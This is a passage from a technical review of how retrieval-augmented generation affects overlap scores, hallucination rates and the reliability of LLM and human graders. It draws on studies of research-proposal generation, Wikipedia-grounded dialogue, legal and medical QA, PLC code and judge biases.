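The systems gave 74 answers in total, of which 45 (61%) were correct. All 74 are hallucinations under the strict rule, which judges answers against the documents, but only 29 are if answers are judged against the facts. A good argument for the strict rule is that a system that fills gaps from memory will also do so where its memory is wrong. The results fit this argument, since 97% to 98% of these systems' answers were correct over the whole test, far more than the 61% on questions without a supporting document. However, 18 questions is a small sample, and they may have been unusually hard.

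Do Rosario and colleagues exempted their baseline from this rule because it had no documents to keep to, so every answer it gave would have counted as a violation. They compared it with the RAG systems on correctness instead, checking all of them against the same known answers. Only 34% of the baseline's answers were correct.

Correctness and support can even move in opposite directions. The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that develops hallucination detectors, to test Google's AI Overviews on more than 4,000 factual questions. Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported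 fell from about 54% to 40%.

Google objected that the questions came from a benchmark with errors in its answer key. Such errors would affect the correctness figures more than the support figures. The support figures have a different weakness. Oumi couldn't see what the model had read and checked each answer against the cited excerpts, so a claim marked as unsupported may have come from another part of the page or from a page that Google didn't cite. The cited text is the right evidence for testing whether a reader can verify an answer, but it can't show whether the model made something up.

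## What happened to the scores when retrieval was added

Adding retrieval can also lower a system's hallucination rate while making its answers less similar to the reference. Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) found this in *FutureGen*, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They removed the sentences about planned future research from published papers, asked the model to write new ones, and used the removed sentences as the reference.

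In other experiments, every similarity score rose. The main difference seems to be whether the retrieved passages resemble the reference more than the model's unaided answer does.

### Proposals for future research

Al Azher and colleagues collected about 8,000 papers from ACL, a language-processing conference, and 1,000 from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The NeurIPS papers had public peer reviews, so the researchers could build another reference from the reviewers' long-term suggestions. Their vector database held 100 randomly chosen papers. For each request, the system retrieved the three closest chunks of up to 512 tokens each.

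One example is a paper about SWAD, a training method. Its authors planned to apply SWAD to other robustness problems, including image classification. Without retrieval, the model proposed trying similar methods in other areas, such as reinforcement learning. With retrieval, it proposed testing SWAD itself on more datasets, which is more specific and closer to the authors' plan. Both proposals have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.20, because the one written with retrieval shares five words with the reference but is 33 words long, while the other shares four ("explore", "the", "of" and "other") and is 22 words long.

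The table lists GPT-4o mini's average scores, first without retrieval and then with it. The similarity scores are percentages, and the LLM judge's grades run from 1 to 5.

| Score | ACL, authors' plans | NeurIPS, authors' plans | NeurIPS, reviewers' suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 24.59 → 21.13 | 26.03 → 21.79 | 26.03 → 26.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 17.69 → 14.19 | 15.54 → 11.89 | 12.34 → 12.43 |
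| BLEU | 2.72 → 3.42 | 2.29 → 1.08 | 1.26 → 1.01 |
| BERTScore | 87.44 → 87.67 | 85.02 → 83.00 | 82.94 → 82.81 |
| Embedding cosine | 50.52 → 49.32 | 68.23 → 63.27 | 62.56 → 62.91 |
| Judge: relevance | 4.07 → 3.96 | 4.63 → 4.04 | 4.37 → 4.56 |
| Judge: readability | 3.19 → 3.18 | 3.82 → 4.87 | 3.19 → 4.89 |
| Judge: overall | not given | 4.29 → 4.15 | 3.65 → 4.52 |

When retrieval was added, ROUGE measured against the authors' plans fell at both conferences. Measured against the reviewers' suggestions, it hardly changed, while the judge's overall grade rose by almost a point. (The repeated 26.03 may be a copying error, but ROUGE-L shows the same pattern.) Authors probably describe their plans in the terms of their own paper, and a model that sees only that paper will tend to reuse those terms. When the model also sees passages from other papers, those terms make up less of its answer. This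 lowers ROUGE less when the reference comes from reviewers, who have their own vocabulary.

Adding retrieval had mixed effects on the judge's grades for the proposals. With the authors' plans as the reference, relevance grades fell at both conferences. Readability grades rose by more than a point on the NeurIPS papers, but they depend heavily on the judge. In a separate comparison, replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3 as the judge raised the readability grade from 3.38 to 4.81.

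Al Azher and colleagues attribute the lower ROUGE scores on the ACL papers to new information from the retrieved passages. Added text does lower F1 when too few of its words match, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also report Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. It rose from 15.87 to 16.95 on the ACL papers, although unmatched new words should lower it. BLEU rose as well. The proposals probably changed in length or repetitiveness too, and averages alone can't separate these effects.

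The retrieval system's context window may explain part of the fall in scores on the NeurIPS papers. It held 3,900 tokens, which is shorter than most conference papers. If GPT-4o mini received the whole paper when it worked without retrieval, the retrieved passages may have displaced part of the paper, along with wording that matched the reference. This is less of a concern for the ACL papers, because the model received only three sections of each.

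Whether retrieval raised or lowered the scores also depended on how the researchers prepared the reference. They first extracted the authors' plans with a simple program, which picked up irrelevant sentences, and then had a language model remove those sentences. The ACL figures in the table use the cleaned version. With the uncleaned version, retrieval raised ROUGE-1 from 17.50 to 21.20 and ROUGE-L from 14.22 to 16.41. If the researchers scored the same proposals both times, cleaning the reference was by itself enough to make retrieval lower the scores instead of raising them.

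For the hallucination rate, GPT-4o mini compared each NeurIPS proposal with the paper and the reference joined together, and labelled it as entailed, neutral or contradicted. The rate fell from 26.26% to 6.74%. (The running text gives 19.52% as the new rate, but that is the difference between the two figures in the table.)

The retrieved passages apparently weren't part of this evidence set. This makes the comparison fairly strict, because a fact the model took from another paper gained no support from the passage it came from. Al Azher and colleagues don't state whether neutral proposals counted as hallucinated. Neutral proposals probably didn't, because a paper seldom entails a suggestion for what to do next, so counting them would likely have pushed the rate well above 6.74%. The drop most likely means that fewer proposals contradicted the paper, and it isn't evidence that the retrieved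 passages supported the new material.

### Feedback from a judge that has seen the reference

The best results on the ACL papers came from combining retrieval with feedback. An LLM judge graded the first draft and explained its grades, and the model wrote a second draft with that explanation in its prompt. With retrieval, this raised ROUGE-1 from 21.13 to 26.58 and cosine similarity from 49.32 to 58.33. Both final scores were higher than those of the first draft without retrieval.

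A fair test of retrieval would compare second drafts written with and without it. Al Azher and colleagues also tested feedback on GPT-4o mini, apparently without retrieval, and cosine similarity rose from 48.07 to 57.03. This gain is almost the same, so feedback probably accounts for most of the improvement.

The feedback could also have raised overlap by passing on parts of the reference. The judge's prompt contains the generated text and the reference, with instructions to list the text's strengths and weaknesses relative to the reference. For the SWAD paper, a judge might remark that the draft omits image classification. The model would then add it, and the score would rise because of the hint.

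The results don't settle whether the feedback leaked the reference. On the NeurIPS papers, feedback without retrieval slightly lowered ROUGE-1, from 37.98 to 37.35, when the reference combined the authors' plans with the reviewers' suggestions. GPT-3.5 also lost a little ROUGE-1 on the ACL papers. The ACL gains could also come from the 100-word limit in the prompt for the second draft. The ACL references average 65 words, so shortening a long first draft would raise its F1 even if the feedback gave no hint of the reference. A judge that read only the source paper could still give useful feedback and couldn't leak the reference.

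### Conversations with and without Wikipedia

An older experiment shows more clearly how the reference affects the result. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) trained chatbots on Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU_DoG, two collections of conversations between paid volunteers. In both, one of the two people could consult text from Wikipedia. The chatbots were given the conversation so far and generated the next reply. The reference was the reply the person had written at that point.

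The researchers computed ordinary word F1 between the model's reply and the reference. They also introduced *Knowledge F1*, which uses the same formula but compares the reply with the Wikipedia text that the person had used. The results for BART-Large, a model with 400 million parameters, were:

| Text given to the model | Wizard of Wikipedia: word F1 | Knowledge F1 | CMU_DoG: word F1 | Knowledge F1 |
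| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 21.0 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| With five retrieved passages | 22.5 | 26.0 | 14.8 | 8.2 |
| With the text the person used | 39.1 | 61.2 | 15.5 | 8.6 |

Retrieval raised Knowledge F1 in both collections but lowered word F1 on CMU_DoG. Perfect retrieval, shown in the last row, nearly doubled word F1 on Wizard of Wikipedia but didn't improve it on CMU_DoG.

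The human replies explain most of the difference between the two datasets. When Shuster and colleagues scored those replies against the Wikipedia text, Knowledge F1 was 35.9 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.21 on CMU_DoG. People in Wizard of Wikipedia often borrowed wording from the text, so a model that did the same matched their replies more closely. In CMU_DoG, people chatted about films, and a model that used the text wrote less like them.

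These two figures exaggerate the contrast, because the Wikipedia text was a single sentence in Wizard of Wikipedia and a paragraph in CMU_DoG. A 15-word reply copied straight from a 200-word paragraph has a Knowledge F1 of only 2 × 15 / (15 + 200) = 0.14, or 14 on this scale. The last row of the table is better evidence of a real difference, since word F1 measures closeness to the human reply, and the length of the paragraph doesn't affect it.

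The fall on CMU_DoG is also small. Shuster and colleagues made their own split of the data to test on unfamiliar films. On the original split, BART-Large scored 15.9 without retrieval and 15.8 with it.

On the paper's own split of the data, ROUGE-L rose from 19.7 to 20.9 while word F1 fell, although both use the same references. The two scores must have had different settings, because ROUGE-L was higher than word F1. The longest common subsequence of two texts can't contain more words than the texts share, so an F1 based on it can't exceed word F1 if both count words in the same way. If this ROUGE-L is a recall score, the results fit the familiar pattern in which replies keep or gain matching words but also gain unmatched ones.

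People checked the replies for hallucinations only on Wizard of Wikipedia. The annotators, researchers from the same laboratory, read up to about 100 replies from each system, all on topics absent from the training data, and marked a reply if any part of it was factually incorrect. They marked 68.2% of the replies from BART-Large without retrieval. With five passages, the share fell to 17.0% for RAG-Token, which can draw on a different passage for each token, and to 7.9% for FiD-RAG, which combines all the passages before writing.

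One conversation was about the French footballer Thierry Henry. The human replied that he was good and is a retired French professional. BART-Large wrote that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG correctly gave his birth year as 1977 and called him the manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made. Counted the same way as the bridge answers, BART-Large's false reply has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.37 and FiD-RAG's reply has 0.36.

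More passages didn't make the replies more accurate:

| System | Passages | Replies with a hallucination | Word F1 | Knowledge F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 22.7 | 22.3 |

(The F1 scores come from a separate set of conversations, also on unfamiliar topics.) With so few replies, the difference for RAG-Token could easily be chance, but the one for FiD-RAG is probably real. FiD-RAG's word F1 rose slightly as its hallucination rate more than doubled, so an evaluator who relied on word F1 would have chosen 25 passages.

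Knowledge F1 fell in both systems, which correctly indicated a problem. Across nine systems, its correlation with the hallucination rate was −0.95, compared with −0.55 for word F1. The one system without retrieval strongly influences these correlations, because its hallucination rate was more than three times the next highest. Knowledge F1 also requires a record of the text each person used, which few datasets have. It still measures similarity to a fixed text, so a true fact from any other passage lowers it.

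### More passages and lower recall in legal answers

Keisha, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *All for law and law for all*, gave GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3 8B one, three, five or ten retrieved passages to answer questions about contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. As the number of passages increased, ROUGE recall fell steadily, while faithfulness and BERTScore F1 stayed level or improved. They concluded that ROUGE recall was misleading and stopped using it.

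A fall in recall needs explaining, because adding facts to an answer can't lower it. Keisha and colleagues suggest that a model with more passages paraphrases more and writes more concisely. Paraphrasing is plausible. The examples they print don't support the point about concision, since in all three pairs the answer based on ten passages is longer than the one based on five. One question asks when a marketing agreement expires. With five passages, the answer gives the date and quotes the clause. With ten, it also gives the starting date, the five-year term and the notice period for ending the agreement early. (The system also adapted its style to the type of question in these examples, so the number of passages wasn't the only difference.)

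A simpler possible cause is that Keisha and colleagues compared the answers with the retrieved passages. They describe their method and results in terms of similarity between the answers and the "contexts", which would normally mean these passages, but their appendix refers to "reference answers". If they used the passages, each one added made the comparison text longer, and recall had to fall unless the answers grew at the same pace. A 40-word answer can cover at most 40% of one 100-word passage, and at most 4% of ten.

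BERTScore could have stayed level even then, because its length limit would have cut off all but the first few passages.

The researchers may instead have used fixed references, taken from the passages that legal experts highlighted as relevant in the benchmark behind these questions. The answers would then have lost some of the experts' wording as the number of retrieved passages grew, perhaps because less relevant passages influenced them. Until it is clear which text the researchers used, this result is not safe evidence that retrieval lowers overlap. The study also had no test without retrieval, so it can't show what happens when a developer first adds it.

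### When the passages resemble the reference

Similarity scores can rise a lot if the search returns texts of the same kind as the reference. Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, collected Chinese patients' questions about cancer and the doctors' replies from an online consultation service. They set aside 350 dialogues for testing, with the doctors' replies as references, and put almost 59,000 others into a vector database. GPT-3.5 then answered each test question with and without similar dialogues in its input.

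Every reported score rose with retrieval. ROUGE-L F1 went from 0.128 to 0.148, BLEU from 0.138 to 0.149 and BERTScore F1 from 0.697 to 0.708. ROUGE-1 precision rose about 18% and recall about 9%, whereas precision falls when a model adds facts that the reference lacks. The retrieved dialogues showed the model what doctors on this service usually include in a reply and how they phrase it.

The size of the gains depended on the quality of the match. The gains above came from matching the new question with the titles of earlier patients' questions. When the system searched the text of the doctors' replies instead, the gains were smaller. BLEU, for example, rose only from 0.128 to 0.134, which could be chance.

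Three medical experts also preferred the answers with retrieval. Their average accuracy grade rose from 3.85 to 4.76 out of 5, so retrieval did more than make the answers imitate the doctors' style. Similarity and quality both improved here, but the experiment can't show how much of the higher ROUGE score came from better medical content.

Muhetaer and colleagues compared GPT-5 and GPT-4o using the same retrieval method. For questions that included both the title and the patient's description, GPT-5 had a lower ROUGE-L F1 than GPT-4o (0.095 against 0.140) but a slightly higher average human rating (4.79 against 4.71). The researchers suggest that GPT-5 departs further from the wording of the references. Some caution is needed with the ratings because the paper describes the raters both as "simulated physician raters" and as three experienced specialists.

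Scores rose even more on a benchmark for factory software. In *Multi-Hardware Benchmarking of Open-Source Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yeh, Luo and Lu (2026) had ten open models write programs for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machines. The programs were in Instruction List, an old language still in use but probably rare in training data. Each of the 285 questions came with a reference program. With retrieval, the model received up to three similar questions and their programs along with the question it had to answer.

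Cosine similarity, BLEU and ROUGE-L rose for all ten models. The researchers also wrote a syntax checker, which tests whether a program uses real instructions, valid operands and a legal structure. It doesn't use the reference, so it can show whether higher overlap came with better programs.

| Model | ROUGE-L without → with retrieval | Programs that passed the syntax check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.065 → 0.363 | 24.2% → 85.3% |
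| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.069 → 0.188 | 70.9% → 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.059 → 0.175 | 8.1% → 14.7% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.043 → 0.077 | 18.3% → 43.9% |

Retrieval clearly helped, raising every model's pass rate, typically by about 47 percentage points. But a larger ROUGE gain did not reliably mean a larger improvement. Llama 3.3 gained more than three times as much ROUGE-L as gpt-oss, but only about a quarter as many points on the syntax check. With retrieval, Qwen3.5 had the highest pass rate but only the sixth-highest ROUGE-L.

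Llama 3.3's low pass rate is partly due to a checker error. Of its 243 answers that failed with retrieval, 214 began with a sentence such as "To design the traffic light...", and the checker parsed "To" as the instruction TO, which needs four operands.

The searchable collection was the test set itself. Yeh and colleagues prevented a question from retrieving its own answer, but many of the questions are near-duplicates. Sixty of them concern traffic lights and differ only in the timer settings. A model that copied the program from a similar question, including its timer setting, would still have high overlap with the reference and pass the syntax check, even though the lights would change at the wrong time.

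Shorter answers probably also contributed to the rise. The prompt asked for a commented program and an explanation, and without retrieval the models tended to write a lot. Every model generated its answer faster with examples, which the researchers attribute to shorter output that followed the examples more closely. Cutting words that don't match the reference raises F1.

### When a model drafts the reference

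Some reference answers are drafted by a model. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RTPhy-ChatBot*, built a chatbot for radiotherapy physics from Llama 3 8B and a database of technical reports. They compared it on 20 questions with three commercial models that could search the web. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models in the comparison, merged all four systems' answers into draft reference answers. Medical physicists then corrected errors but kept most of Gemini's structure and phrasing.

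| System | Experts' average score (out of 5) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTPhy-ChatBot | 4.0 | 0.513 | 0.275 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 0.491 | 0.240 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.9 | 0.610 | 0.440 |
| Moonshot-v1 | 3.8 | 0.539 | 0.284 |

The experts, who didn't know which system had written which answer, found almost no difference overall. Gemini's ROUGE-L was about 0.16 higher than any other system's, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because Gemini helped write the reference answers. The two systems with the highest expert scores had the lowest ROUGE scores, although the expert scores are too close for their order to mean much.

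Scores differed more on individual questions. On one about the contrast standards of three kinds of scanner, all three experts gave RTPhy-ChatBot full marks, while the commercial models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

This study didn't compare the same model with and without retrieval, but its method of writing references would distort such a comparison. If the baseline model also writes the references, its answers without retrieval have an advantage because their wording is already similar to the references. Adding retrieval would then raise similarity scores only if the improvement outweighed that advantage.

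### When to expect a fall

Only some of these experiments tested the same models with and without retrieval:

| Study | Models | Reference | Overlap after adding retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Azher and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Plans by the paper's authors (cleaned text) | ROUGE fell |
| Al Azher and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Suggestions by reviewers | ROUGE almost unchanged |
| Shuster and colleagues, CMU_DoG | BART-Large | Replies with little wording from Wikipedia | Word F1 fell slightly |
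| Shuster and colleagues, Wizard of Wikipedia | BART-Large, T5-Large, BlenderBot 400M | Replies with much wording from Wikipedia | Word F1 rose |
| Muhetaer and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Doctors' replies from the collection searched | All scores rose |
| Yeh and colleagues | Ten open models, 7B to 122B | Programs from the collection searched | All scores rose |

Adding words to an answer lowers its F1 only if the share of those words that match the reference is below half the current score, so answers that start with a low score gain easily. The factory programs' ROUGE-L started at around 0.06, which is partly why they gained so much.

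Scores are therefore most likely to fall when the unaided answers already resemble the reference and retrieval makes them longer. They are also likely to fall when the writer of the reference worked without the documents that the system searches, because the model then replaces wording that matched the reference with wording that doesn't. The two collections of conversations are the best evidence for this, since the model and the retrieval method were the same in both. The evidence from *FutureGen* is weaker because the amount of source text in the input may have changed too.

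All of these models are well behind the best now available. A stronger model needs less help from retrieval, so the gain in quality may be smaller. In tests by Muhetaer and colleagues, retrieval raised GPT-3.5's overall rating by 0.71 points and GPT-4o's by at most 0.14, though on different questions. The effect on similarity scores doesn't have to shrink too, because a model that was already right can still add facts from the passages or adopt their wording.

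A developer can estimate whether retrieval will raise or lower overlap before running a full evaluation, by comparing the references for a sample of requests with the retrieved passages and with the model's unaided answers. If the references have less in common with the passages than with those answers, overlap will probably fall. The texts should be of similar length, since a long passage has a low F1 with almost any short reference. Counting only uncommon words, as Shuster and colleagues do in their Rare F1 score, also helps, because nearly every pair of English texts shares "the" and "of".

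## How far judgments of quality and support can be trusted

If retrieval lowers ROUGE but graders prefer the new answers, the case for retrieval depends on the graders, so it matters which ones are used. In the *FutureGen* tests, switching to a different LLM judge changed the readability grade by more than a point, about as much as adding retrieval did.

### Grading quality and checking support

Graders judge an answer's quality, meaning how relevant, complete and coherent it is, and separately check whether the passage supports it. A judge that sees the request but not the passage could reasonably give bridge answers B and C the same quality grade, although only B is fully supported. A perfect support checker would give full marks to a sentence copied from the passage, even if the sentence doesn't answer the question.

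An early comparison shows how hard it is to grade the quality of an answer without a reference answer. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic grades with human scores for answers to 100 questions about books and films. Ragas' "answer correctness", which compares an answer's statements with those in the reference, had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.79 with the human scores. Ragas' "answer relevance" uses no reference. A model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the score is the average cosine similarity between their embeddings and the real question's embedding. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.15 to 0.48. On 50 Italian questions about finance, the best measure reached 0.53.

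The judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, so current models would probably do better, but some of the gap comes from the design of the measures. "The bridge opened in 1923" counts as a relevant answer whether or not the date is right. The human graders also saw the reference, which helps any measure that uses it. Answer correctness, as Oro and colleagues describe it, counts any statement found only in the answer as an error. Answer A therefore scores 0, which is an improvement on ROUGE, but B and C both score 0.67, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

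A judge's skill also depends on the kind of error. *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (Mehta, Ojo and Curry, August 2026) reports tests on 500 altered answers. A small model had reworded or negated the answers or changed their numbers, and people had checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. The results are AUC values, the probability that an evaluator scores a rewrite with the same meaning above one with a different meaning, so 0.5 is chance.

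On negation, an LLM judge of meaning reached 0.695, a faithfulness score reached 0.542, and BERTScore recall reached 0.297, which is worse than chance. On numbers, the faithfulness score did best, with 0.854, but that test may have been very small, since some of its other results are 0.111 and 0.222, which match one ninth and two ninths. The LLM judge was strongest on synonyms, with 0.828. Approximate string matching reached 0.331 on synonyms and 0.324 on paraphrases.

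### Three judges and 916 repaired answers

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much a hallucination rate can depend on the judge. They took 916 answers from RAGTruth that a trained detector had flagged, and had a language model check each claim against the source. They then tried three ways of repairing the claims that failed this check: deleting them, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. The second and third methods also deleted a claim if they produced no acceptable replacement or rewrite.

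Three LLM judges from different families labelled every version of every answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if the judge found at least one unsupported span.

| Judge | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

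For the same rewritten answers, the rate is 65.2%, 70.5% or 97.7%, depending on the judge. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, although the small difference between replacement and rewriting under Llama could be due to chance. The judges agreed much less about individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.48 for pairs of judges. RAGTruth's human annotators had found no hallucination in 176 of the original answers. Qwen classified 25.6% of these as free of hallucination, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%.

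The results support the conclusion that repair reduced the number of answers these judges objected to, and that deletion reduced it most. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 points according to Qwen but 4 according to Gemma, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The judges' shared ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. Deletion left 62% of the claims in place, replacement 72% and rewriting 79%, so a judge that flagged claims at random would have produced the same order. Mulakkayala and colleagues decline to call deletion the best method for readers, because it kept only 64% of the text and nobody tested whether the remaining text was useful.

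### When a judge's errors differ between conditions

A judge that makes mistakes can still compare two systems correctly if it makes the same mistakes on both. Let *t* be the true share of answers with a hallucination, R the judge's recall, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of clean answers that it flags. Then

reported rate = R × t + f × (1 − t)

If *R* and *f* are the same with and without retrieval, the reported difference is (*R* − *f*) times the true difference. It is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign, as long as the judge is better than chance.

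The repair results suggest that these error rates change. Qwen flagged 74.4% of the original answers that people had labeled clean. If that false-alarm rate had stayed the same, Qwen's reported rate would have been at least 74.4% after repair, even if deletion had removed every hallucination, but it was 54.4%. Llama's and Gemma's reported rates also fell below their false-alarm rates on the original answers, which were 78.4% and 97.7%. If the human labels are right, all three judges must have raised fewer false alarms on the repaired answers, perhaps because those answers contained fewer claims to flag.

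Retrieval could raise or lower the judge's error rates. Suppose that 20% of answers contain a hallucination both with and without retrieval, and that the judge always catches 90% of them. If retrieval makes the answers longer and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 15%, the reported hallucination rate rises from 22% to 30%, even though the true rate is still 20%.

In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's hallucination grades with a clinician's. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 150 questions, mostly about recovery after surgery, with and without passages from patient-education material. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a clinician who didn't know which system had written each answer then graded hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). The rank correlation between their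 grades was 0.90 without retrieval and 0.80 with it. The researchers suggest that automatic grading may be less reliable for more complex or nuanced answers.

The lower correlation doesn't prove that the judge became less accurate. Correlations also fall when scores are closer together, and the standard deviation of the clinician's grades fell from 1.57 to 0.64 with retrieval. Treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones gives a rough estimate of the typical gap between judge and clinician, about 0.7 points without retrieval and 0.4 with it. Both gave an average grade of 2.3 without retrieval, and with it the judge averaged 1.4 and the clinician 1.3. In this study, relying on the judge would have led to the same conclusion as relying on the clinician.

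A bigger concern is that the judge and the clinician both checked the answers against the same reference answers, which came from the same material as the retrieval database. The comparison was also unequal, and good agreement between the two graders can't correct for that. Thirty of the 150 questions had nothing to do with surgery, and only the systems with added knowledge were told to decline them. The baseline answered all 30, which probably raised its hallucination grades and made it easier for the graders to agree.

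### Agreement when nearly every claim is supported

Percentage agreement can hide a poor support checker. For *ragR*, two people and a GPT-4o-mini judge that followed the Ragas procedure labelled the same statements as supported or unsupported. The statements came from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

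κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

| Documents | Statements | Judge and people: agreement | κ | Two people: agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomy | 131 | 90.1% | 0.26 | 95.4% | 0.60 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 93.1% | −0.01 | 95.4% | 0.62 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 90.3% | 0.30 | 96.1% | 0.75 |

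The figures for the policy brief imply that the two people marked about 6% of the statements as unsupported. A judge that approved every statement would therefore have agreed with them about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the actual judge did. The judge and the people seldom marked the same statements as unsupported.

Average scores were closer, but the judge was too generous on one document and too harsh on the other. Its average faithfulness scores were 0.98 for the policy brief and 0.83 for anatomy, while people gave 0.95 and 0.92. Such errors alone could produce a difference of 0.05 between two systems. All the questions were answerable from the documents, and the same model wrote and judged the answers, so the test provides little evidence about failed searches or other judges. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models. But better judges will often grade better systems,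 and a few false alarms distort the hallucination rate more when hallucinations are rare.

### Length, family resemblance and citations

Judges also have preferences that have little to do with support. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured two such preferences in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one.

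Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, after the researchers accounted for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage because they can be more complete. But when retrieval makes answers longer by adding facts, a preference for length favours retrieval whether or not those facts are supported. The same preference can work against retrieval when its answers are shorter, as they were in the postoperative study, where answers averaged 113 words with retrieval and 562 without it.

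To measure self-preference, Ansari and colleagues compared rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive value means the model placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places, with values ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges favoured answers from their model family by a similar amount (1.27). This measure does not treat every win as bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them highest, and its bias was 0.97.

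Other measurements are less uniform:

- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* is the title of a 2026 paper in which a Gemma and a Llama judge raised their own families' win rates by 3.8% and 2.6% relative to other judges, while a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8%.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports modest leniency towards the judge's own family after adjusting for how strict each judge was.
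- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference after subtracting human scores for the same answers.

The last result matters because a family's answers may really be better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons mix the two effects.

If the same model writes the answers with and without retrieval, a judge's preference for its own model family should partly cancel out. The preference can still favour retrieval if the retrieval system has an extra step that uses a model from the judge's family. This may have happened in the repair study, where a Qwen model selected the claims to repair and the Qwen judge's scores then showed the largest improvement. The preference could also favour the baseline if the retrieved passages make an answer sound less like the judge's own writing.

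Citations are a more direct problem, because a system with retrieval usually has sources to cite and a baseline doesn't. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls the preference for cited answers, whether or not they are correct, "authority bias". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a similar preference for a confident tone. To test for authority bias, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers.

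*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of four LLM judges with those of researchers on 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. When an answer's range of sources was one standard deviation wider, the LLM judges were 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and the researchers were 1.8 points more likely. The LLM judges could not open the sources. A larger number of citations didn't have the same effect, and one LLM judge, Skywork, strongly preferred answers with fewer.

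On a smaller dataset, Hou and colleagues corrupted the reference lists without changing the answers. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges were much less sensitive to wrong links than to references that looked wrong.

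### The limits of human graders

People have some of the same habits. On the smaller dataset, with 169 pairs of answers, human experts were 21.4 points more likely to prefer an answer that was one standard deviation longer, a larger effect than for any of the LLM judges. On the larger dataset, length had no clear effect on people's choices. The human graders could consult the cited sources in both datasets, but they may not have read them. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts use shortcuts to judge citations.

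Experts also disagree about quality. In the study by Prabha and colleagues, three clinicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Their kappa was 0.62 for the baseline, 0.68 with retrieval and 0.45 for a system that combined retrieval with extra training. The 0.45 is low partly because almost all of that system's answers were correct, an effect that also lowered kappa in the *ragR* tests. Still, the three clinicians agreed on all four systems' answers for only 93 of the 150 questions.

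Judging quality and checking support call for different graders. Only someone with medical training can tell whether advice about a surgical drain leaves out something important. Checking support mostly takes patience, and an expert who knows that a claim is true may accept it without finding it in the passage. The annotators for *ragR* had to judge statements by the supplied text, without outside knowledge or web searches, and they agreed on at least 95% of them.

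### Which remedies work

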